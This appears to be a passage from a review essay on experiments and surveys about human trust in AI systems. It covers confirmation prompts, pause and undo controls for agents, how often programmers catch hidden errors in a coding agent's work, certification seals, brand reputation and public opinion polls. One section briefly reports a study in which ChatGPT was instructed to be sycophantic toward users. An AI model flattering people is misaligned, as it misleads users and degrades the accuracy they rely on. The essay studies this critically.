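*Balancing automation and control* (Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler form of approval. Employees in Germany used a chatbot to request a business trip from Hamburg to Munich. One version submitted the request as soon as it had the details, while the other first showed the details and asked for confirmation. The abstract lists 451 participants, but the main analysis covers 462.

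Confirmation had no significant effect on ratings of trust, perceived autonomy, transparency, ease of use or usefulness when each was analysed separately. There was a small difference when all five were analysed together, but a difference of that size would occur by chance almost 5% of the time.

This is stronger evidence about a single control than most experiments provide, because the two versions differed in little besides confirmation. But Hennekeuser and colleagues tested the versions in separate phases, so other differences between the phases could have affected the ratings. Participants also had little to lose, since they were making a request for a fictional employee. They might care more about confirming a payment from their own account. The experiment did not measure whether confirmation helped people catch mistakes, which is the main reason to require it.

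A request for approval can also put pressure on the user. In *Trust the AI, Doubt Yourself* (Shajari, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 30 computing students gave occasional advice to an AI agent playing Pac-Man, sometimes with five seconds to respond. The time limit did not affect their trust in the agent, but it lowered their self-confidence. The share who expressed trust rose from 20% before the interactive game to 70% afterwards. The increase doesn't show that giving advice builds trust, because every participant gave advice, and the first questionnaire asked about AI agents in general while the second asked about this agent.

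### Pausing, editing and undoing

The best result for control over agents comes from the user study of TaskVM, whose pause and restore functions performed very differently in the technical tests described earlier. Yang and colleagues had 37 people supervise an agent through two interfaces. With TaskVM, they could pause the agent, edit the task, undo actions and see the separate verifier's reports. With the other interface, they watched the agent's screen and gave it instructions in a chat window.

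| Measure | TaskVM | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.54 | 4.36 |
| Felt able to stop and redirect the agent (1 to 7) | 5.68 | 4.43 |
| Intervention correct when first checked | 34.3% | 34.3% |
| Intervention correct at the end of the task | 51.4% | 51.4% |
| Median time to intervene | 85 seconds | 66 seconds |

Participants trusted the agent more with TaskVM and felt more able to stop it, but their interventions succeeded exactly as often with either interface. The difference in speed could easily be due to chance.

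The identical success rates are weaker evidence than they look. By the end of the tasks, 18 people had succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with the chat window, one with neither, and nobody with both. If success with one interface had been independent of success with the other, about nine people should have succeeded with both, with a probability of about one in a billion that nobody would. Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in how individuals intervened, but this would not explain why everyone who succeeded with one interface failed with the other. Success seems more likely to have depended on the schedule, such as which task each person did with which interface. If so, the study provides little evidence about whether TaskVM helps people intervene correctly.

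The participants also watched replays of earlier runs, and the software matched their interventions to scripted continuations. This kept the agent's behaviour the same with both interfaces, so the higher trust cannot be due to a more capable agent. But with replays, the agent's mistakes had no consequences for the participants, and the study cannot show how well their interventions would have worked on a live agent.

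The increase in trust could have come from any of TaskVM's features, including the separate verifier or a clearer display. Pausing, editing and resuming were part of every task, and users of the chat window could also redirect the agent, so the study compares two ways of intervening and has no group that couldn't intervene. The clearest difference in behaviour was in the use of undo. Eleven people used it 17 times with TaskVM, while two people used it four times with the chat window. Most of the uses with TaskVM came outside the two tasks that called for it. If people like to explore because they can undo their mistakes, the ability to undo may have contributed more to trust than the ability to pause.

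### Whether people intervene in time

A person who shares control with a machine may become worse at stopping. *Sharing control with a machine impairs human response inhibition* (Bissett, Achyutuni and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 40 people in an experiment modelled on partially automated cars. Participants had to cancel an action when it became inappropriate, either alone or with a system that usually stopped it for them. They knew that the system would sometimes fail, and when it did, they were worse at stopping than when they were solely responsible. Bissett and colleagues' conference paper, *Shared control impairs cognitive control*, reports that people slowed down significantly when the machine did not intervene.

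A short delay can matter in a car. At 100 kilometres an hour, each extra tenth of a second before braking adds almost three metres to the stopping distance. Still, sharing control can be worthwhile even though it impairs the driver. Suppose that a driver alone would stop in time in 90% of emergencies, while the automatic system does so in 80%. If the driver catches only 70% of the cases that the system misses, together they stop in time in

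0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 94%

of emergencies. They would do worse than the driver alone only if the driver caught fewer than half of the system's failures. These numbers are invented, but they show why an engineer should test the person and the machine together. Adding the driver's usual performance to the machine's would give 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 98%, which is too optimistic.

Bissett and colleagues measured how people stop their own actions within moments. Someone supervising an AI agent usually has longer, but first has to recognise that something is wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this recognition in *Looks Fine to Me*, with 36 programmers who each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, contained an error and failed an automatic check on two, and contained a hidden error but passed the check on the other two. Participants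 knew that the check covered only basic functions. They could read and change the code, run their own tests or question the agent before accepting its work.

They fixed the hidden error in only 28 of 71 cases. In one task, for example, the agent's billing program ignored refunds. A participant could find the error by testing a charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero, but not by running the supplied example again. Most of the participants did check the work in some way:

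| What participants did about a hidden error | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more errors in other ways. The biggest drop was between checking anything and checking something relevant. A company that counted how often its staff reviewed an agent's work would therefore overestimate how well they oversee it.

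In 34 of the 43 cases in which participants missed the error, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had missed an error as when they had fixed one. Experience helped, with beginners fixing about 17% of the hidden errors and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents did not seem to help.

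In the second half of the experiment, after seeing the results of their first three tasks, participants fixed 51% of the hidden errors, up from 28% in the first half. They checked about as often but recognised more of the errors. Feedback may have taught them what to look for, although practice could also explain the improvement.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a hidden error came immediately after a task with a failed check, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came in between, they fixed it in only one of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. Overall, participants fixed hidden errors about equally often before and after they had seen a failed check.

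People who supervise agents outside the laboratory could do better or worse than these participants. Several participants pointed out that a programmer whose own product is at stake has more reason to look carefully. But agents there make fewer errors than the one in the experiment, which was designed to be wrong in four of six tasks, and a long series of successes may make people less attentive.

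For the travel agent, these results suggest that a stop button would be most useful against errors the user can see, such as a hotel in the wrong city. It would help less if the agent overlooked a strict cancellation rule, because the user would see an ordinary booking and have no reason to press the button.

### Isolating the effect of a stop button

Most of these experiments test another kind of control, or combine stopping with other powers:

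| Experiment | What people could do | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Change some predictions | The freedom to modify, within limits |
| Hsu and colleagues | Move a working or fake slider | The slider, and whether it worked |
| *Plan-Then-Execute* | Edit plans, and approve or change steps | Involvement in planning and in execution |
| Hennekeuser and colleagues | Confirm an action | Confirmation |
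| Yang and colleagues | Pause, edit, undo and see independent checks | The whole interface |
| Bissett and colleagues | Stop their own action | Sharing responsibility for stopping |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Check, correct or accept code | Whether an error was visible |

Only Bissett and colleagues studied stopping on its own. They tested how well people stop, but did not compare trust with and without a stop button. None of the experiments in the table shows that adding a stop button to an otherwise unchanged agent makes people trust it more.

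To test this, researchers could give three groups the same booking agent and let them spend real money on its bookings. The first group would have no stop button. The second would have one that halts the agent and cancels provisional bookings. The third would have one that closes the window but leaves the agent running. The researchers would refund this group's losses and explain the deception afterwards. If people with the fake button let the agent spend more than people with none, perceived control has increased their reliance. Any further difference between the two groups with buttons would probably appear only after people had pressed the button and seen what happened.

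The groups would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.2 at the usual threshold for statistical significance, each group would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392 people.

The agent should also make both obvious and hidden errors in some of the bookings. The researchers could then count how often people stopped it before a bad payment and how often they needlessly interrupted a good booking. Participants with a stop button might check the bookings less carefully because they expect to be able to stop the agent later. In that case, the button could increase both their trust and their losses.

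## Experiments on brands, labels and reassurance

A company can also try to win trust by changing only what people hear about an AI system, such as who made it or which seal it has earned. Seals raised reported trust considerably in some experiments and not at all in others. When people also learned how well the system had performed, that affected their trust much more than the seal did.

### Who made the system

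*eRollin' On Green* (Cech and Wagner, 2019) presents a case study of the project in which Vienna residents trusted a carbon-footprint tool mainly because researchers had built it, rather than for its explanations. Their reasoning may have been sound. Knowing who made a tool can reveal its purpose, which Lee and See count among the proper grounds for trust. A research group has less reason than a car-rental company to make rented cars look clean, and most residents could not have detected a biased emissions figure by reading an explanation of how the tool used it.

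But the residents had worked with the researchers on the tool, and nobody offered them the same tool under a company's name. They might have trusted a company that had involved them as closely. Looking up a carbon footprint also carries little risk for the user.

*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) found a weak correlation (0.23) between university students' ratings of ChatGPT's reputation and their trust in it. Reputation no longer predicted trust once the analysis accounted for other qualities, such as expertise and ease of use. Reputation could still affect trust indirectly. If a good name makes students think ChatGPT has more expertise, and they trust it for that reason, adjusting for perceived expertise will hide the effect of the name. All the students rated the same company's product, so the study cannot show how they would have reacted to a different name.

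People may also judge a company and its products separately. Duenser and Douglas point out that someone can distrust a company's values but trust one of its products because it has worked well, or because they trust the rules it complies with.

### Certification seals

A certification seal indicates that somebody has checked a system against a list of criteria. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues tested the Digital Trust Label, which a Swiss foundation developed for digital services. Each of 302 Swiss adults chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as diagnosing an illness. They rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, read about the label, and then rated both again as if the AI had earned it. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes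 ones.

The label probably caused some of this increase, but no control group gave a second rating without it. Between the two ratings, participants also answered questions about how important the label's criteria were and whether the label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, so many could have guessed what the researchers expected.

The three experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) had control groups. In the first two, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that screened applicants with an AI system called MyJob. Those who saw a seal for "trustworthy AI" rated MyJob as more competent than those who did not. They also rated it higher on a set of statements that included "MyJob cares about my well-being".

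Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, found no effect on trust. Their 520 participants in Germany imagined inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it an adviser should invest. One group had a human adviser, and the other three had a program called FinBot. Of the FinBot groups, one read nothing about quality checks, one read that TÜV, a German testing organisation best known for inspecting cars, had certified the program, and one read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that it worked correctly.

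A proof of this kind is much stronger evidence than a test. Testers can try only some of the possible customers, whereas a proof can establish that FinBot will recommend a low-risk portfolio to every customer who wants to avoid risk. It still made no difference to trust:

| Seal or claim | Participants | Scale | Difference in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Trust Label, high stakes (Scharowski) | 302 | 0 to 100 | +9.1 |
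| Digital Trust Label, low stakes (Scharowski) | 302 | 0 to 100 | +6.6 |
| Simple seal on MyJob, first experiment (de Almeida) | 128 | 1 to 7 | +0.95 |
| Simple seal on MyJob, second experiment (de Almeida) | 232 | 1 to 7 | +2.06 |
| Seal listing principles on MyJob, second experiment (de Almeida) | 232 | 1 to 7 | +2.63 |
| Seal listing principles on MyJob, third experiment (de Almeida) | 846 | 1 to 7 | +0.81 |
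| TÜV certificate (Tausch) | 520 | 1 to 5 | −0.10 |
| Mathematical proof (Tausch) | 520 | 1 to 5 | −0.12 |

The figures from de Almeida and colleagues measure trust in the system's competence, and the number of participants covers the whole experiment. The last two differences could easily be due to chance.

De Almeida and colleagues found that the same seal on the same imaginary system, MyJob, raised trust by 2.63 points in one experiment but by 0.81 in their third. They recruited participants for the first two through social media and direct messages, and most were young people living in Germany. The third used a representative sample of the British population, so its result is probably a better guide to the public. If anything, its design should have produced a larger difference, because the comparison group read that MyJob "has not received a certification label".

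The wording of the descriptions may explain why Tausch and colleagues found no effect. They told participants that the TÜV certificate did not ensure that FinBot worked correctly, and their description of the proof had a similar caveat about standards and processes. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that the labelled system met established criteria for trustworthiness, without any such caveat. Stating a seal's limits might therefore remove much of its effect on trust. But the two studies also differed in the task, the country and the questionnaire, and neither compared the same seal with and without a caveat.

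Tausch and colleagues still see signs that the proof affected behaviour, because the median investment was €65,000 with the proof and €50,000 without any information. The averages were closer, at €56,020 and €51,673, and neither of the study's tests found a significant difference. The true average could be anywhere from about €3,000 lower with the proof to €12,000 higher. The proof made people feel they understood FinBot better, with average ratings of 3.30 out of 5 compared with 2.95, although it did not explain how FinBot chose investments.

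### What a seal certifies

For the Digital Trust Label, independent auditors check a service against 35 criteria, 20 of which concern security and data protection, and a separate committee reviews their report. The label is valid for three years, with two audits in that time. In separate interviews with 12 people, Scharowski and colleagues found that some wanted a measure of accuracy and worried that without one the label could lead to "blind trust". Only two of the 12 said that the category "fair user interaction" covered what they had expected. A patient who assumes that a labelled system makes better diagnoses may therefore be relying on something the auditors did not check.

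Tausch and colleagues describe a similar misunderstanding in the early days of online shopping. The WebTrust seal certified a shop's business and security practices, but researchers found that it also raised customers' expectations of the products.

None of the systems in these three studies existed outside the experiments, so no auditor had examined them. TÜV's AI laboratory was real but did not yet certify AI systems. The increases in trust therefore show what a seal could achieve, whether honest or false.

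Many people may not know which seals are real. In a British survey not specifically about AI, Amtivo's *Britain's trust problem* reports that 37.4% of men and 26.7% of women claimed to know a trust mark that the surveyors had invented. Those most confident that they could spot a fake were over three times more likely to claim this. Amtivo sells certification and has an interest in showing that customers are confused, but these answers are hard to explain without some confusion.

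People's trust in a label may depend on who issues it. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, but that trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Those people may be more trusting of both institutions and technology. In the interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025), interviewees disagreed about whether companies should certify their own AI or leave it to a third party. One wanted a central body so that not everyone could make up their own label.

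A seal can also reduce trust in systems that do not have one. In the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, people who had just seen a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one less. This would be sensible if most reliable makers had the seal, since its absence would then be a warning. When a seal is new and few makers have applied for it, its absence provides little information, and a reliable maker without it could lose customers.

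### Principles, warnings and tone

Companies often publish principles for their AI, and the experiments on MyJob give some idea of what this achieves. The more detailed seal listed the European expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. In the second experiment, it raised trust in MyJob's competence by about half a point more than the simple seal did. Participants could not check whether MyJob met any of the requirements, so they were responding to the list itself.

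More information does not always raise trust, as Li and Aral found when they highlighted uncertain statements. Such highlighting depends on how sure the system is of each statement, as well as on how it communicates this. Steyvers and colleagues found that well-placed expressions of doubt helped people, and users do not get that help from a chatbot that sounds confident about everything.

It is difficult to change a chatbot's tone without changing its answers. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 50 people used the standard version of ChatGPT and 50 used a version instructed to be sycophantic. The researchers excluded people whose sycophantic version malfunctioned by prioritizing accuracy over flattery. The remaining people in that group may therefore have received worse answers as well as more flattery, so comparing the two groups' trust cannot separate these effects.

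A more human manner does not reliably win trust either. The students' ratings of how human ChatGPT seemed did not predict their trust in it once the analysis included its other qualities. Ana Valenzuela, who worked on the meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues, partly attributes people's dislike of robots to the discomfort they feel when a machine seems almost human but has some odd traits. In *A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness*, Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues (2024) suggest another reason, that people expect more human behaviour from a robot that looks human and may doubt that it can do the job if it pours a glass of water awkwardly.

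### Comparing seals with design features

Effect sizes seem to favour labels over explanations, though they may not be a sound basis for ranking the two. Scharowski and colleagues report effect sizes of up to 0.51 for their label, while the correlation in Atf and Lewis's meta-analysis would correspond to a difference of about 0.4 for explanations.

However, Scharowski and colleagues divided the average change in trust by the standard deviation of the changes, which was 17.9 points for the high-stakes uses. The ratings themselves varied more, with a standard deviation of 30.8 points before people saw the label, because those who gave a high rating the first time tended to do so again. Dividing by this figure gives

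9.1 / 30.8 ≈ 0.30,

and now explanations appear to do better. The data are the same, so the ranking depends on a choice of method.

Researchers also decide how strong to make each feature they test. They could compare a famous seal with a confusing explanation, or an unknown seal with a clear explanation, and get opposite results. The comparison group also matters, because telling people that a system has no seal may lower their trust and make the seal look more effective than it would if they were told nothing.

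These problems are smaller when one experiment varies both things. Li and Aral varied links and a general explanation of AI search, and only the links raised trust, and only slightly. None of the experiments on seals described here also varied an explanation, a log or a stop button, so they cannot show whether a seal has more effect than these features, or whether an explanation helps more when people already trust the maker.

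### Seals and performance

Two experiments varied both a seal and the system's performance. In the second half of their experiment, Tausch and colleagues told participants how their imaginary investment had performed over five years. A randomly chosen half read that it had gained 10% a year, and the other half read that it had lost 3% a year. An investment of €50,000 would have become about €80,500 in the first case and €42,900 in the second.

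Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after news of a gain than after news of a loss, a very large effect, whereas neither the certificate nor the proof had made a noticeable difference. But the two outcomes were very far apart, and the difference between a gain of 2% and one of 1% would presumably have mattered less.

The response to performance was not entirely warranted either. The message attributed the result to market conditions as well as FinBot's strategy, and even good advisers lose money in bad markets. Blaming the market evidently did not prevent a large loss of trust. It may have reduced that loss, but there is no way to tell, because everyone who read about a financial loss also read this excuse. An apology might work differently because the company would accept the blame, but neither experiment tested one.

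Tausch and colleagues had also expected trust to fall more after a loss if FinBot had a certificate or a proof, because people would feel let down. The results did not clearly support this. Trust fell by slightly different amounts for the four advisers, but no two of them differed significantly.

The other experiment did find such disappointment. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the study by the consultancy OwnYourAI, describes 644 people who used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. The system was either reliable or unreliable, and either certified or uncertified. Before using it, people trusted the certified system more (3.53 on average, compared with 3.19) and reported being slightly less vigilant. After using it, they based their trust mainly on its reliability, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect. But an unreliable system fell further short of people's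 expectations if it was certified, and this lowered their trust.

With the unreliable system, the certificate also made people more likely to correct their own wrong answers when the AI was right. OwnYourAI calls this more appropriate reliance, but it is only half of Schemmer and colleagues' measure. The other half is whether people keep their own right answers when the AI is wrong. A certificate that made people follow all advice more often would improve the first half and worsen the second.

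### Whether trust in a brand lasts

Critics of branding might take the second experiment as proof that the trust it creates is shallow. But trust based on any advance information should matter less as people gain experience. For example, a user might expect a familiar company's travel agent to get 95% of bookings right and an unknown company's agent 80%, and give each expectation as much weight as ten actual bookings. If each agent then gets 36 out of 40 bookings right, the user's estimates become

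(9.5 + 36) / 50 = 91% and (8 + 36) / 50 = 88%.

The brand's advantage has shrunk from 15 points to 3, although the user has behaved reasonably. Trust based on a technical explanation that the user read once, before the first booking, would shrink in the same way. An explanation of each booking is different because, unlike a logo, it can give the user new information every time.

In this calculation, people always trust the familiar company at least as much as the unknown one after the same results. Disappointment could change that if people punish a broken promise more than an ordinary mistake. The certificate experiment suggests that this is possible, but not that people generally end up trusting certified systems less than uncertified ones. It is also unclear how long a brand's effect lasts when users rarely see errors. Participants in the experiment by Tausch and colleagues received five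 years of results in one message, but someone who uses a travel agent twice a year may take much longer to find out how good it is.

Until then, a reputation can be informative because the company has something to lose. Suppose that a well-known travel company earns an extra €20 million a year because customers trust its name, and that it could save €15 million by releasing its agent without proper tests. If customers discover the resulting failures, with probability *q*, the company loses the extra earnings for five years. Its average loss from skipping the tests is then

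5 × 20 × *q* = 100*q* million euros.

The company is better off running the tests if *q* is above 15%. An unknown company that could save the same amount but earns only €1 million a year extra would lose at most €5 million, so it would skip the tests even if discovery were certain. In this example, customers are right to choose the familiar name, even if they know nothing about either company's tests.

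The argument depends on customers finding out about failures. They would soon notice if the agent booked hotels in the wrong city, but perhaps not if it regularly chose rooms that cost €10 more than necessary. If *q* is only 5% for such errors, even the well-known company gains by skipping the tests. Records that an independent auditor can examine make discovery more likely, which gives customers better reason to rely on the company's name. Likewise, the issuer of a seal risks its reputation only if people can find out that it certified a bad system.

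## Surveys of what people say would earn their trust

Researchers can also ask people what would make them trust AI. Large majorities approve of almost every safeguard that pollsters suggest, so these answers show little about which ones matter most. Preferences become clearer when people have to choose between features. Many people also use AI even though they say they don't trust it much.

### Safeguards that nearly everyone approves

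*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent survey, which a University of Melbourne team ran online with 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Respondents rated how far they agreed that "I would be more willing to trust an AI system" under each of eight conditions. The question was about either AI in general or a particular use, such as healthcare.

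| Condition | Agreed |
|---|---|
| People can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
| Someone monitors the system's accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| The organisation trains its employees in responsible use | 84% |
| People can correct, override or challenge the output | 84% |
| Laws, regulations or policies govern its use | 84% |
| It follows international AI standards | 83% |
| It is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
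| An independent third party provides assurance | 74% |

The override condition comes closest to interruptibility, and monitoring has something in common with traceability. The list did not include explanations.

KPMG, an auditing and consulting firm, helped pay for the study and has a commercial interest in its advice that organisations can build trust by investing in governance and assurance. KPMG's *The age of Intelligence* (2025) presents the results alongside the firm's own recommendations. The university team says it worked independently. The condition most like an auditor's service came last, which is some evidence that the survey was not designed to sell audits.

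Seven of the eight conditions are within four points of each other, probably because respondents give up nothing by agreeing. Hardly anyone would object to staff training or clear accountability, and some people tend to agree with any survey statement. The question also doesn't measure how much more willing people would be. Someone whose trust would rise from 10 to 12 out of 100 can agree just as readily as someone whose trust would rise from 10 to 90, and "somewhat agree" counts the same as "strongly agree". A customer of the travel agent might approve of records, confirmations and a stop button but be unwilling to wait an extra minute or pay an extra euro for any of them.

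Other surveys had similar results. Fathom (2025), a group that campaigns on AI governance, found that more than 75% of Americans supported guardrails in each area it asked about, including transparency and human oversight. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* asked whether employers, companies and schools should have to disclose when AI evaluates people or makes decisions about them. For each requirement, 76% or 77% agreed and fewer than 6% disagreed.

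A British survey found larger differences and did ask about explanations. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) asked 3,513 UK residents from a randomly recruited panel what would make them more comfortable with AI. Laws and regulation were chosen by 72%, procedures for appealing against decisions by 65%, and information on how an AI system had reached a decision about them by 61%. This order fits Knowles and Richards's argument that the public relies on rules and their enforcement. But a law could guarantee appeals and explanations, so some people who chose laws may have had these in mind.

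### Confidence in companies and governments

Many Americans doubt that companies or the government will provide adequate safeguards. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) reported that the 2,051 adults in its poll tended not to expect AI companies to manage the technology responsibly on their own. In a CBS poll from May, two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure that AI is used appropriately.

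The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February. It found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%.

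People are more positive about some other institutions. Fathom found that 56% of Americans trust independent experts to govern AI. In the Melbourne survey, people had the most confidence in universities and healthcare institutions. In emerging economies, 84% of people had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies, compared with only 64% in advanced economies.

Gillespie and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate what best predicts trust in AI. Institutional factors, which combine the belief that current laws are adequate with confidence in the organisations using AI, had a weight of 0.62. Expected benefits had a weight of 0.23, AI literacy 0.11, and concern about risks −0.08. They conclude that institutions are the strongest driver of trust.

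The model can't establish this, because everyone answered all the questions in a single survey. People who are generally optimistic about AI may say both that they trust it and that the laws are adequate. This seems quite likely, since 83% of respondents knew of no law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country, so many must have judged the adequacy of rules they could not name. The model also can't show that institutions matter more than design, because it doesn't measure whether a system can explain itself, keeps records or can be stopped.

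Changes in opinion along party lines are better evidence that trust can move without any change in design. Between 2024 and 2026, a period in which a Republican president replaced a Democratic one, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in government regulation of AI rose from 54% to 74%. Among Republicans, it fell from 70% to 61%. Rutgers researchers found a similar reversal when they asked about confidence in AI itself to act in the public interest:

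| | Late 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 56% | 44% |
| Republicans | 45% | 56% |

Overall confidence stayed at about 46%, but the opinions of the two parties' members moved in opposite directions. Members of both parties could use the same chatbots, with the same explanations and controls, so differences in design can hardly explain this. Their views of the government and of technology companies probably explain more.

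### Making people choose

In a conjoint experiment, people choose repeatedly between versions of a product that combine its features in different ways, so someone who likes both records and stop buttons must sometimes give up one to get the other. Suppose people choose a booking agent 60% of the time when it has an open record and 40% of the time when it does not. If the researchers combined the features at random, the record raises the agent's chance of being chosen by 20 percentage points, averaged over its other features.

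Researchers can also include price as a feature and estimate how much customers would pay for the other features, which an approval question cannot show. For example, if adding €10 to the price lowers an agent's chance of being chosen by 8 percentage points and a stop button raises it by 4, customers value the button at roughly €5.

In a study at the software company SAP, *Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context*, Paimann, Valarini and Juhl (2026) asked 22 workshop participants to rank eight principles for AI agents. The principles came from a separate design workshop, an expert review and earlier publications. Human control came first, with 65% of participants placing it in their top three, compared with 60% for reliability and safety and 40% for transparency.

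Paimann and colleagues then designed 12 screens for an agent that helps a logistics employee load trucks. The screens varied in how much they showed of the agent's work, whether they warned about doubtful recommendations, and whether they had a button to stop or pause the agent. In an online experiment, 107 people with experience of AI at work made 1,139 choices between pairs of screens:

| Change to the screen | Increase in the chance of choosing it | Plausible range |
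|---|---|---|
| Status, next steps, data sources and reasoning, instead of a loading indicator | 37.8 points | 31.9 to 41.9 |
| Warning about low-confidence recommendations | 22.5 points | 15.9 to 28.2 |
| Stop or pause button | 5.1 points | 0.0 to 10.1 |

The stop button's effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Paimann and colleagues suggest that respondents may not have understood what the button would do. People may also value a stop button less on a prototype screen, where a badly loaded truck has no consequences for them.

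The experiment and the workshop ranking defined control differently, which may explain why the experiment's result looks like a reversal of the ranking. In the ranking, human control included confirming critical decisions and knowing the agent's next steps in advance. The experiment counted knowing the next steps as transparency and did not test confirmation. The workshop participants may have cared more about seeing and approving what an agent does than about stopping it.

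The experiment does not show that transparency matters more to trust than anything else. Respondents chose the screen they preferred, and nobody measured whether they would depend on the agent. The most transparent screens combined a progress report with reasons and sources, so the 37.8 points could come from any of these. The features tested did not include accuracy, price or the maker's reputation, so the experiment cannot show how transparency compares with them.

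It also forced fewer trade-offs than conjoint experiments can. Twelve screens make 66 pairs. In 42 of these, one screen is at least as good as the other on all three features, so people who want more of each give up nothing by choosing it. Only the other 24 pairs make them accept less of one feature to get more of another. Adding a drawback, such as slower work, would have made more of the choices difficult.

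### What users want from agents

Interviews and user studies can show when people want AI systems to be explainable, traceable and interruptible. *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. In the first phase, the researchers, mostly from Apple, reviewed existing systems and interviewed eight practitioners.

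According to MacDailyNews' *Apple studies what real users expect from AI agents* (2026), people wanted more control over actions with real consequences, such as making purchases, changing payment details or contacting others. People unfamiliar with an interface also wanted explanations, a view of intermediate steps and pauses for confirmation, even when little could go wrong. People quickly lost trust when agents made mistakes or assumptions without saying so.

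If so, the travel agent should ask before it pays, but it doesn't need to ask before every search. It should also tell the traveller it has assumed they need no checked luggage. However, users can lose trust over an assumption only if they notice it, and in the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, only three participants noticed that the agent had guessed the price of a child's aquarium pass.

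*AI and Agency* (Iyer, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans who use generative AI. Users who felt more able to shape a model's outputs also felt more in control of their experience and reported that AI had increased their capabilities more. Feeling in control may help people get more out of AI, but skilled users may also feel in control because they get better results. The finding concerns steering a chatbot's answers and provides little evidence about the value of being able to halt an agent.

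### Using AI without trusting it much

Use of AI has grown, but opinions of it have remained unenthusiastic or worsened. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of 3,488 American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though the 2024 question was worded slightly differently. In the 17 countries that the Melbourne team had also surveyed in 2022, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while willingness to rely on AI fell in most of those countries.

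The contrast between AI use and trust can be overstated. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* covers a poll of 1,397 adults that Quinnipiac University published in March 2026. The share using AI for research had risen from 37% to 51% in a year, but trust had hardly changed, despite the headline. In both years, about three-quarters said they could trust AI's information only "sometimes" or "hardly ever". "Sometimes" is a reasonable answer about a tool that is sometimes wrong, and people who give it may be using AI sensibly and checking what matters.

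The users and the distrustful are also partly different people. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) asked 1,090 American adults in November 2025 how often they used AI in their personal lives and how much they trusted its information:

| Personal use of AI | Share of adults | Had some or a lot of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 21% | 80% |
| Weekly | 16% | 73% |
| Occasionally | 26% | 56% |
| Never | 38% | 20% |

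Only about half of adults had some or a lot of trust in AI, but most users did. The figures imply that roughly 20% of all adults, or nearly a third of users, used AI while having little or no trust in it. More than half of this group used it only occasionally. NORC suggests that trust and use reinforce each other, although people who trust AI more may simply be more likely to start using it.

Some people have little choice about using AI. In the Rutgers survey of 5,154 adults, 31% of employed respondents said their job required it. Others trust AI with one task but not another, which fits Jacovi and colleagues' idea of a contract. Although 72% of respondents had used a major AI tool, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority without human supervision.

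People also separate their own interests from society's. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos in which 57% called AI bad for society but 50% called it good for them personally. Someone who holds both views might use AI every day and still vote to restrict it.

### Expectations and causes

People who say human oversight would make them more willing to trust AI are predicting their own reaction, and they may be wrong. In the Melbourne survey, 84% said this about being able to correct or override a system. Yet when Hennekeuser and colleagues had a chatbot ask for confirmation before submitting a travel request, trust ratings did not change significantly. The situations differ, but a company that relied on the 84% could easily overestimate how much a confirmation button would increase its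 customers' trust.

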